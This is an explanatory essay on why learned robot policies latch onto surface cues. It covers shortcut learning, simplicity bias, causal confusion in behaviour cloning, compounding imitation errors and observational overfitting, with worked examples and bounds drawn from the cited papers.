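# Why Purely Statistical Learning Overfits Sensory Signals and Yields Task Models That Are Hard to Inspect or Update

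## The claim and the terms it needs

Most robots that learn their tasks do so by statistical learning. Engineers collect examples of sensor readings and suitable actions, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. Critics hold that this procedure fits the wrong things and produces a model that is hard to read or correct. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a learned robot controller that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, as in its demonstrations. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar failures in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They took six models of the same general kind and swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. In five models, the gripper then closed almost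 exclusively where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

The general criticism is older than these models. In *Learning Structured Task Related Abstractions*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Penkov (2019) wrote that statistical learning methods "tend to overfit to sensory signals" and often miss the structured abstractions on which a task depends. He described the resulting models as typically black boxes, hard to inspect or update and limited in how far they generalise. These claims describe tendencies, but in his lay summary he drops the hedges and states that data-driven methods do not let a robot generalise or transfer its knowledge to new tasks. A single counterexample would refute that version, so the hedged version is the one worth testing.

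Penkov's task-related abstractions are things like the position of a bolt. A fixed list of movements will screw in a bolt from one starting position but fail from others, because the right movements depend on where the bolt is. A short program that takes the bolt's position as input works wherever the robot can find the bolt: move to the head, align with the axis, insert the tool, turn until the torque reaches a set level. The program doesn't depend on the colour of the workbench, and a robot that can find bolts can use the same ability to loosen them. Penkov contrasts this with the game of Go, where a program reads the relevant concepts, stones and positions, directly from memory, whereas a camera supplies only pixels. His remedy was to use a neural network to recognise the symbols and a program to determine what to do with them.

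### Policies and how they learn

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. For a robot arm, the observations might be camera images and joint angles, and the actions might be motor commands.

Two ways of learning a policy from data matter here. In behaviour cloning, people record demonstrations, often by steering the robot themselves, and training adjusts the network until it outputs the recorded action for each recorded observation. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) identifies generalising beyond the expert's data as the method's core difficulty. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Some reinforcement-learning systems also learn a world model, which predicts how an action will change the situation, and use it to plan their actions.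 Others learn the policy directly.

The soup controller is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its builders start with a network that has already learned from images and text and can locate a named object in a picture. They then train it on robot demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to Zhang and colleagues, the hope is that the network will still be able to find a named object after this training, so that the arm can reach the object in new places.

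A task model is whatever a system has stored about what a task requires. It may consist of explicit rules or be implicit in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) expect a useful task model to include the role each object plays, which steps must follow one another and which can overlap, how things must sit relative to each other, where the critical contact points are, and how much force to apply. The soup controller fell short on a basic item in this list, the relation between the can and the basket.

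### Why end-to-end training displaced staged pipelines

For decades, roboticists built policies in stages. Perception estimated the state of the world, planning chose what to do, and control turned the plan into motor commands. Speech transcription also worked in stages, from audio clips to phonemes to words to sentences. End-to-end learning replaces these stages with one model trained to map raw input directly to final output. In his talk *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots*, Jang (2021) points out that single models far outperformed staged pipelines in speech, vision and language once data and computing power were plentiful.

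One reason is that every boundary between stages fixes what information gets through, and the designer has to choose it in advance. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, by Levine, Finn and colleagues, measured the effect of this on a PR2 research robot, using tasks that included pushing a block into a shape-sorting cube. At the cube positions used in training, the end-to-end policy succeeded in 26 of 27 trials. A conventional design, in which a vision system estimated the cube's position and passed that estimate to the control layers, succeeded in none. The estimate was accurate to about a centimetre, but the hole allowed an error of only a few millimetres. A third design, which passed on the vision system's richer internal features instead of the final estimate, succeeded 19 times. The narrow interface therefore accounted for much of the difference in performance, but features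 learned for estimating positions were also not the best ones for inserting blocks.

In the same experiments, the policies coped with moderate clutter but did poorly when the backdrop changed drastically or when other objects touched or hid the target, a weakness that critics would later criticize.

A pipeline also requires someone to know how to divide up the task. Karkus, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning*, give the example of folding clothes, where nobody may know a good way to represent the state of the clothes. End-to-end training removes the need to specify the stages or the representation by hand, but a model that makes few assumptions needs many more examples. Their method keeps the stages but trains them together, so that each can adjust to the faults of the others.

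### Overfitting and shortcut learning

Penkov's word "overfit" needs care. In the classical sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on fresh data of the same kind. The standard check is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test the model on it.

A model can pass this check and still have learned the wrong rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been sorting by position. Nothing in the training data favoured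 shape over position, or over a count of white pixels, which would also have worked because the moons were smaller. Position was a surface cue, a feature that is associated with the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a cue and fails when the cue no longer matches the right answer. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it is later used in, exposes the shortcut.

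Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, carry the idea over to robots with a simple piece of notation. Let *u* stand for the factors that determine the right action, such as the instruction and the position of the object, and *v* for everything else in view, such as camera angle and background. Write *x* for the whole observation, *y* for the action and π for the policy. The correct action depends on *u* alone. The policy has learned a shortcut when its choice depends on *v* as well:

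π(*y* | *x*) ≠ π(*y* | *u*)

The opportunity arises when *u* and *v* are dependent in the training data, that is, when *p*(*u*, *v*) ≠ *p*(*u*) *p*(*v*). If every demonstration filmed from the left shows one task and every demonstration filmed from the right shows another, the policy can identify the task from the camera angle and ignore the instruction. In an example from Xing and colleagues, three policies, all trained on a pooled collection of more than a million robot episodes, were instructed to put a spoon on a towel. All three went for a coke can instead, and the coke can task appears only in a different part of the collection.

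Most of the evidence against learned robot policies concerns shortcuts rather than classical overfitting. Grant and colleagues note that VLAs succeed in over 90 per cent of trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, but fail when an object shifts by a few centimetres. A classically overfitted policy would have failed the ordinary trials too. The usual defences against overfitting do little against shortcuts, because a randomly chosen test set contains the same coincidences as the training set, and so does more of the same data. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

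Jang defends shortcuts, counting them among the reasons to prefer end-to-end learning. His example is the honeybee, which slows down for a landing by keeping constant the rate at which the view ahead expands. Experimenters could make the bees speed up or slow down by spinning a spiral pattern on the wall. The rule takes little computation, and it serves bees well because the surfaces they land on do not normally spin. Geirhos and colleagues allow that which rule counts as "intended" depends on who is judging. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore assumes a range of situations in which the policy ought to work. For a household robot, that range surely includes baskets that move.

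### Four claims in one

Penkov's complaint combines four claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that the learned policy fits surface cues, which an experimenter can test directly by changing the cue while leaving the task alone. The second is that nobody can read the policy. Grant and colleagues say that when a VLA-driven robot fails, there is no principled way to find out why except to watch it, whereas a conventional robot's equations are open to inspection by design. Jang, who is on the other side of the larger argument, concedes that deep networks are opaque and hard to debug at scale. The third is that the policy is hard to change locally. An engineer may want to correct where the soup goes without changing anything else the robot does. The fourth is that adding structure, in the form of explicit symbols, programs or planners, would reduce any of these problems.

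A rule can be readable and still rest on a surface cue, as "grass, therefore cow" does. A structured model can also be readable but inaccurate. Karkus and colleagues built a planner into a network and tested it on a toy problem, a small grid in which a robot had to reach an apple without stepping in puddles. The safe route took six moves and the planner could look only four ahead, so with an accurate model of the robot's movements it found no safe route. After end-to-end training, it took the best route, but the module that predicts the effect of each move had learned to predict that one step to the right would carry the robot two squares. Anyone inspecting that module to learn how the robot moves would have been misled.

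### Built-in structure against general methods

The case for structure comes largely from cognitive science. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguish two views of learning: finding features that predict a label or a reward, and building models of how the world works and using them to explain, imagine and plan. They argue that human thought firmly fits the second view. It draws on an early grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, causal models, the ability to compose new ideas from familiar parts, and the ability to get better at learning itself. They suggest that more of this structure could be built into networks or learned from earlier experience with related tasks.

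Marcus goes further in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), arguing that systems without detailed, structured internal models of the world will never be reliable, however much data they are trained on. His simplest example is a basic neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. Trained only on even numbers, it copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110, because every number in its training ended in 0. A person would have seen that every digit follows the same rule. Marcus also cites GPT-2, a 2019 text generator, which placed a customer's clothes at "my mom's house" after reading that they were still at the dry cleaner's. He argues that GPT-2 had no internal model of the situation and no way to update one. Far stronger language models now handle such questions routinely, but their behaviour does not settle whether they acquire such a model from training alone.

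Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research. Researchers who build their own understanding into a system gain an early advantage but then reach a plateau. As computing power gets cheaper, more general methods that make better use of it overtake their systems. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, where a program using massive search beat Kasparov in 1997, in Go some twenty years later, in speech recognition from the 1970s on, and in computer vision. He advises building in only the methods by which a system can discover things for itself. He would leave out simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents, which is nearly what Lake and colleagues recommend building in.

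His position still leaves room for some structure. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which means applying the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution is a modest assumption built in by hand, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that it would have prevented a network from taking the position shortcut with the stars and moons.

Marcus replies that Sutton's successes come from closed-ended problems such as games and speech recognition, while common sense has to cope with situations nobody listed in advance. Jang also starts from the open-endedness of everyday situations but reaches the opposite conclusion. Spreading jam on toast seems to need only three or four subroutines, but the toaster may be unplugged or the last slice in the loaf may be lying crust side up, and a programmer who tries to write a rule for every such case will never finish. Their positions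 don't fully conflict, because Marcus wants a model that the system keeps up to date, while Jang objects to a hand-written catalogue of contingencies. They do disagree about whether people can specify the useful structure in advance, and the answer depends on the task. Sutton's argument is about performance and doesn't require the winning system to be legible or correctable in parts, so he could be right about the long run even if Penkov is right about black boxes.

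## Theory: why low training error does not single out the intended rule

Training compares candidate rules by how well they reproduce the recorded actions. If two rules reproduce them equally well, something other than the data determines which one the network learns.

We can describe such ties in the notation of Xing and colleagues, where the correct action is *y* = *f*(*u*), *u* stands for the relevant factors, and *v* stands for the irrelevant ones. Suppose each value of *v* occurs with only one value of *u* in the training data. Then some function *h* recovers *u* from *v*, and the rule *f*(*h*(*v*)) gives the same action as *f*(*u*) on every training example. For instance, if the left-hand camera filmed only the spoon task, then "the camera is on the left" and "the instruction mentions a spoon" have the same training error on any measure. Only a new combination, such as the spoon instruction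 filmed from the right, can separate them.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition for a shortcut. Besides being correlated with *u*, *v* must be easier to learn. The correlation depends only on the data, while ease of learning also depends on the network and how it is trained.

### How much one factor reveals about another

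Xing and colleagues measure the correlation with mutual information. The entropy *H*(*u*), which equals −Σ *p*(*u*) log₂ *p*(*u*), is the average number of bits it takes to specify *u*. It is 0 if *u* never varies and 2 if *u* takes four values equally often. The mutual information *I*(*u*, *v*) is the number of those bits that *v* already supplies. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a normalised score, which is 0 for independent factors and 1 for factors that determine each other:

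*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*))

Suppose that a dataset consists of two equally large sub-datasets, recorded in different laboratories, which have no values of *u* or *v* in common. Suppose also that *u* and *v* are independent within each sub-dataset. Specifying *u* then takes one bit to identify the sub-dataset, plus however many bits it takes, on average, to specify *u* within it. The same holds for *v*:

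*H*(*u*) = 1 + (*H*(*u*₁) + *H*(*u*₂)) / 2

*H*(*v*) = 1 + (*H*(*v*₁) + *H*(*v*₂)) / 2

Since no value of *v* occurs in both sub-datasets, *v* reveals which one an example came from. It reveals nothing further about *u*, because the two are independent within each sub-dataset, so *I*(*u*, *v*) = 1. Let *C* be the sum of the four within-dataset entropies. Then *H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*) = 2 + *C*/2, and

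*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2 / (2 + *C*/2) = 4 / (*C* + 4)

If each laboratory recorded one task from one camera angle, *C* = 0 and the score is 1. If each recorded four tasks from four angles, all equally often, every entropy is 2 bits, so *C* = 8 and the score is 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within sub-datasets weakens the correlation.

However, the score falls only because the entropies grow, while the mutual information stays at one bit. With four tasks in each laboratory, the camera angle still rules out half of the eight tasks, and a policy could use just enough of the instruction to choose among the other four. That mixed rule also fits the training data perfectly. If each laboratory instead recorded a single task from sixteen angles, *C* would again be 8 and the score 1/3, but the angle alone would identify the task, so a rule based only on the angle would fit the training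 data as well as the intended rule. Variety in the irrelevant factors can make a shortcut harder to learn without making it less accurate on the training data.

Overlap between the sub-datasets has a more direct effect, since a camera angle that both laboratories used does not identify either. For this case Xing and colleagues give an upper bound:

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) ≤ 1 − *C* / (*C* + 4 − *S*)

*S* is the probability that falls on shared values, summed over both factors and both sub-datasets, so it lies between 0 and 4. When *S* = 0, the bound equals the earlier formula. With *C* = 8 and half of each distribution on shared values, *S* = 2 and the bound drops from 1/3 to 1/5. With complete overlap, *S* = 4 and the bound is 0.

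Both results assume sub-datasets of equal size and independence within each one. Xing and colleagues regard independence as approximately true because each group records under controlled conditions, but they found one sub-dataset where people's activity changed the background over time, so particular tasks coincided with particular backgrounds. The assumption that sub-datasets barely overlap fits robot data better, since only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in the large pooled collection they studied appear in more than one sub-dataset.

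The proof of the bound also requires each shared value to be equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition the paper does not list. Without it, the bound can fail. Let *u* and *v* each take two values, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in one sub-dataset and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. Every value is shared, so the bound is 0, but the true score is about 0.32. Anyone collecting data to break a correlation therefore has to make sure that the combinations occur and balance how often they do.

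### A worked example with two numbers

A policy might not use a correlation that exists in the recordings. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the policy's weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A very small model shows why this tends to produce a policy that uses the correlation.

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the input be *y*(1, 3), meaning (1, 3) for one label and (−1, −3) for the other. The first number is the intended feature and the second is the surface cue. The model multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. Its squared error is the same on every example:

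(1 − *w*₁ − 3*w*₂)²

The error is zero whenever *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1. This holds for the weights (1, 0), which use only the intended feature, for (0, 1/3), which use only the cue, and for infinitely many mixtures of the two.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Starting from (0, 0), every step moves the weights in the direction (1, 3), so they always have the form (*t*, 3*t*). The error reaches zero when *t* + 9*t* = 1, which gives weights of 0.1 and 0.3. If the cue flips, an example with the label +1 has the input (1, −3), and the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The output has the wrong sign because the cue outweighs the first number, which is still correct and would have been enough by itself to determine the label.

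The two numbers carry the same information about the label in training, but the cue gets more weight because it is larger. If the cue were one ninth as large, so that the input was *y*(1, 1/3), the same test would give +0.8. The result also depends on the initial weights. If they are (1, 0), the error is already zero and training does not change them.

Xing and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why robot policies ignore instructions. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its factor and the action. This covariance grows as the factor's values spread out. In the pooled robot data, camera images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. They suggest that policies therefore learn the visual differences first, though applying the linear result to a large robot policy is a hypothesis.

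Training examples that break the correlation remove the tie. If one example in a hundred has its cue flipped, (1, 0) becomes the only pair of weights with zero error. Gradient descent will eventually find it, but it corrects the difference between the two rules about 280 times more slowly than it learns what they have in common, so the model will still follow the cue if training stops early.

### Simplicity bias

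A network might learn a cue first because of its size or its simplicity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strong the pull towards simple rules could be. Other researchers had credited this pull, known as simplicity bias, with helping networks to generalise.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. Colour separates white swans from most bears with a nearly straight boundary, but it fails on polar bears. Shape needs a more complicated boundary but is almost always right.

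They built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each determined the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples. In one dataset, shuffling all 249 complex features did not affect how well the network separated the classes, while shuffling the simple feature reduced its performance to chance. The networks could learn the complex features with full accuracy when the simple one was absent.

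The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle at the bottom. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, that training puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature and leaves the weights on the complex one close to their starting values.

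In these cases the data gave no reason to prefer either feature. In a further test, each complex feature could predict the label perfectly, while the simple feature could predict it only 95 per cent of the time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98 and nearly 100 per cent, more than the simple feature could explain, so besides learning a shortcut they had evidently overfitted in the classical sense by memorising many of the exceptions.

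Shah and colleagues designed their data to expose this bias, and they conjecture that it occurs more widely. Testing that is hard partly because it is unclear what counts as a feature in an ordinary photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because no general definition existed. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

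### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A large patch of background may be less predictive than a small object but much more available.

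To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut. They controlled how often each agreed with the label, then mixed both into an input of 100 numbers. They could make the shortcut more available by amplifying it, or make the core feature less available by passing it through extra random network layers, which a classifier would have to undo. Even the statistically best classifier uses an imperfect cue if it adds information, so they counted only reliance on the shortcut beyond that classifier's as shortcut bias.

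When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive. In one such setting, the core feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. Deeper networks showed more bias in this setting.

Size had a similar effect in images. A standard image network relied too heavily on a large coloured circle when a smaller square predicted the label better. Shrinking the background in bird photographs, or removing its colour, helped networks classify birds shown against the wrong kind of scenery. By this measure, a robot's camera viewpoint should be a highly available cue, because moving the camera changes almost every pixel, while moving a can by a few centimetres changes very few.

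Hermann and colleagues also prove that networks with a common kind of nonlinear unit have an availability bias and that linear networks do not. The linear result is consistent with the example with weights 0.1 and 0.3 because it concerns how much the overall pattern of predictions shifts when a feature is rescaled. In their linear model, the pattern stays the same apart from a constant factor, but the model still weights each feature in proportion to its size, as in the example.

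Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, challenge the idea that linear networks escape the problem. The proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes that examples of the same kind hardly vary, which Lim and colleagues consider risky because real examples are scattered. They treat the training data as a set of clusters, such as waterbirds over water and the much rarer waterbirds over land. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the trained model gives each cluster's direction a weight of size

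π*m* / (*s* + π*m*²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from the origin and *s* is the average variance within clusters. Take *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.1. A cluster with 95 per cent of the examples gets a weight of 0.90, and one with 5 per cent gets 0.33. If *s* is only 0.001, both weights are close to 1 and the imbalance almost disappears. The common pattern therefore keeps its advantage after training has finished, because examples vary.

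Lim and colleagues also find that the preference can survive methods that limit how far a network pushes examples away from its decision boundary. Earlier work had blamed shortcuts mainly on that tendency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) separately proves that, under a certain condition, very wide networks learn the spurious feature faster than the core one at the start of training, again for a simplified kind of data.

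### When simplicity helps

These results make simplicity bias look like a defect, but a simple rule can also be the intended one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the effect depends on how much data there is. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule *p*, for *N* examples, is

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

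As an invented example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and needs no extra. The shortcut has the smaller total up to 2,000 examples and the intended rule has the smaller total beyond that, so more data would fix the problem. But if the cue never fails in training, both rules have the same *D*, and the shortcut's total stays smaller however much data there is.

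More data can also do harm. A still more complex rule might recognise which environment an example came from and use whatever correlations hold there. It would predict the training data best but could fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained a small hidden watermark that indicated its environment. The networks relied on the digit's shape with a moderate amount of data but switched to the watermarks with more. In a separate test with coloured digits, they relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more.

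Across these experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, which strongly supports the theory on data of this kind. However, the theory's candidate rules use entirely separate features, while the trained networks blended features near the switching points. Real tasks also offer many cues that are each only partly reliable.

The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a faster method used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

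In one experiment, researchers trained image networks on handwritten digits with one added bright pixel, whose location also gave the answer. On the same data, the network trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better, because the pixel was now the strongest feature and gradient descent learned it first. Earlier papers had claimed that simplicity bias makes gradient descent worse than Muon when the data contain spurious cues. These results show that which optimizer does better depends on the strength of the cue.

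Another of their experiments shows that networks with the same training error can learn different rules. A small network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input codes into the same four outputs, through any of seven output channels. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of code and channel. Gradient descent and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly. The network trained with gradient descent also handled the other 35 pairings, while the network trained with Muon had memorised the training pairings and generalised poorly.

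Since the preference comes partly from the training procedure, changing the procedure can weaken it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that trains a network, finds the directions that dominate its weights, and trains again with those directions blocked. Repeating this produced more varied features in a test case with extreme simplicity bias. Whether it works in larger networks is an open question.

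### Structure with the wrong variables

The theory does not prove that statistical learning must end in a shortcut. The shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well only if the cue never fails in that data. Even then, which rule is learned depends on the network, the algorithm, the starting weights and the amount of data.

Building in structure does not remove the ambiguity either. It reduces the number of rules a system can learn, which helps if the intended rule remains and the shortcut does not. In the two-number example, a model restricted to the first number would learn a weight of 1 and answer correctly when the cue flips. A model restricted to the second would learn a weight of 1/3. It would be equally easy to read and also fit the training data perfectly, but it would output −1 when the cue flips, which is further from the truth than the unrestricted model's −0.8.

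A symbolic program has the same problem. If its vocabulary includes "the camera is on the left" but nothing about the instruction, it can reproduce every demonstration in the spoon example and still fetch the wrong object when the camera moves. Adding the instruction to the vocabulary is not enough, because the demonstrations alone do not determine which of the two the program should use.

Marty and colleagues note that the length of a rule's description depends on what the learner already knows. They suggest that pretraining in varied environments could shorten the description of the intended rule, so that a network would learn it from fewer examples. Hand-built variables can have the same effect if the designer has chosen the ones the task depends on.

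## Theory: what changes when the model acts, and what varied experience buys

So far, the training data have been fixed and the policy's output has not affected its next input. But a robot's actions change what it observes next. Demonstrations therefore contain traces of the demonstrator's earlier actions, which the policy can use as surface cues, and one wrong action can put the robot in situations that no demonstration covers.

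### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive by copying a person. It receives pictures of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the light is already on in most frames where the driver is braking. The network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so it never starts to brake. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

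The first network has treated an effect of braking as its cause. A test on held-out recordings would not reveal this, because a person was driving in those too. The light stops predicting the right action only when the network drives, so the network causes its own distribution shift.

Extra information can therefore make a clone worse. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to what the policy observed in five simulated tasks, for instance by printing it as a number in the corner of an Atari game's screen. These clones either needed many more demonstrations to match ordinary clones or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower when they played.

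De Haan and colleagues cite the same pattern in results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. When driving in the game, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

A car's recent path largely reveals what the driver was just doing, and the driver is usually still doing it. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds. The rule "repeat the previous action" is right in 49 frames out of 50, but a car that followed it would never start or stop braking.

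*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls this a latching effect, in which a robot that has begun to brake keeps braking. It disputes the causal diagnosis and attributes the failure to a policy's actions changing its later inputs, a shift it proposes to measure and correct for directly. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) keeps the causal diagnosis and treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the light and the braking.

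To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues find the true causes by experiment. If an observation has *n* separate variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 16,384 for the 14 variables of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They train a single network with random variables masked, so that it can act on any of these sets. Then they run it with different masks and keep the variables associated with higher total reward. In Hopper and a simpler task called MountainCar, the method identified the correct variables within tens of runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number.

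The resulting policy is more robust, and it is easier to read because it comes with a list of the variables it uses. But the method works best when the variables already separate causes from everything else. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the score after 30 runs dropped from −137 to −145. In a version that queries the expert instead of running the policy for reward, it dropped from −140 to −165. Trial runs can also be costly or dangerous, so *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) tries to prevent the confusion during training, without trial runs.

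### Compounding errors

A cloned policy can also fail without a misleading cue. Suppose that it chooses the wrong action in 0.1 per cent of the situations the expert meets, and that the task takes 100 steps. If mistakes had no consequences, the expected number of them would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. But a mistake can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where it may get every later step wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost can then grow with the square of the task's length:

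*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *eT*²

*J* is the expected total cost over *T* steps, each with a cost of at most 1. The policy is π, the expert is π\*, and *e* is the policy's average error rate in situations the expert encounters. In the example, *eT*² = 0.001 × 100² = 10, which is a hundred times the naive figure.

The bound holds because the probability that the policy ever leaves the expert's path is at most *eT*, here 0.1, and leaving it adds at most *T*, here 100, to the loss. The expected loss reaches 10 only if the errors come at the very start. For example, a policy with a 10 per cent chance of a wrong first action and no chance of a later one also has an average error rate of 0.001. If the risk is the same at every step and the robot never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross,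 Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) has a formula for a case where a second mistake can cancel the first, which yields about 4.7. The extra loss can never exceed *T*, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound as the smaller of *T* and *eT*².

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which collects training data in the situations the policy itself reaches. In each round, the policy runs, an expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. Let *e* now be the error rate in the policy's own situations, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is at most *uTe*. If the expert can always correct a mistake at a cost of 2, this bound is 0.2 instead of 10. If a mistake can't be corrected, as when a robot drops a glass, *u* can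 be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

Later work found that plain behaviour cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. With *n* demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the extra cost is at most a constant times

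*T* log|Π| / *n*

so it grows in proportion to the task's length. This is possible because a demonstration tests a candidate over a whole run. A candidate that departs from the expert in a tenth of all runs has less than a one in 30,000 chance of matching a hundred demonstrations, and each run where it does depart costs at most *T*.

The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the expert's policy is among the candidates, and that the learned policy uses the same weights at every time step. If each step has its own separate policy, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the expert's choices vary, as a person's often do. The theory also assumes that training finds the best-fitting candidate. A policy that brakes only when the light is on is wrong each time the driver begins to brake, so a perfect fit would rule it out. In practice,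 a trained network can still rely on an easily learned cue like this if only a few frames contradict it.

Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that querying the expert interactively cannot improve on cloning in general. They still expect such querying to help in practice, and suggest existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

These bounds suit discrete choices better than the continuous movements of a robot arm, where *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that errors can compound more severely. One of its remedies, action chunking, commits the policy to several movements at a time. With chunks of ten, a task of 100 steps takes ten decisions, though the robot cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that researchers often justify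 long chunks by this reduction in decisions, and tests the explanation with a variant of DAgger.

### What the reward leaves open

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the policy trains on the consequences of its own actions. A car that braked only when the light was on would crash during training and lose reward. But the reward is a single number that does not show which parts of the picture mattered. Any cue that stays reliable throughout training can still control the policy.

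Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained a policy on 47 levels, rewarding it for moving right, and tested it on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. The game is predictable enough that the timer indicates the character's progress. A policy shown only the scoreboard and timer still reached the target reward in training.

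When the researchers blacked out this part of the screen during training but left the clouds visible, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the effect was modest but probably real.

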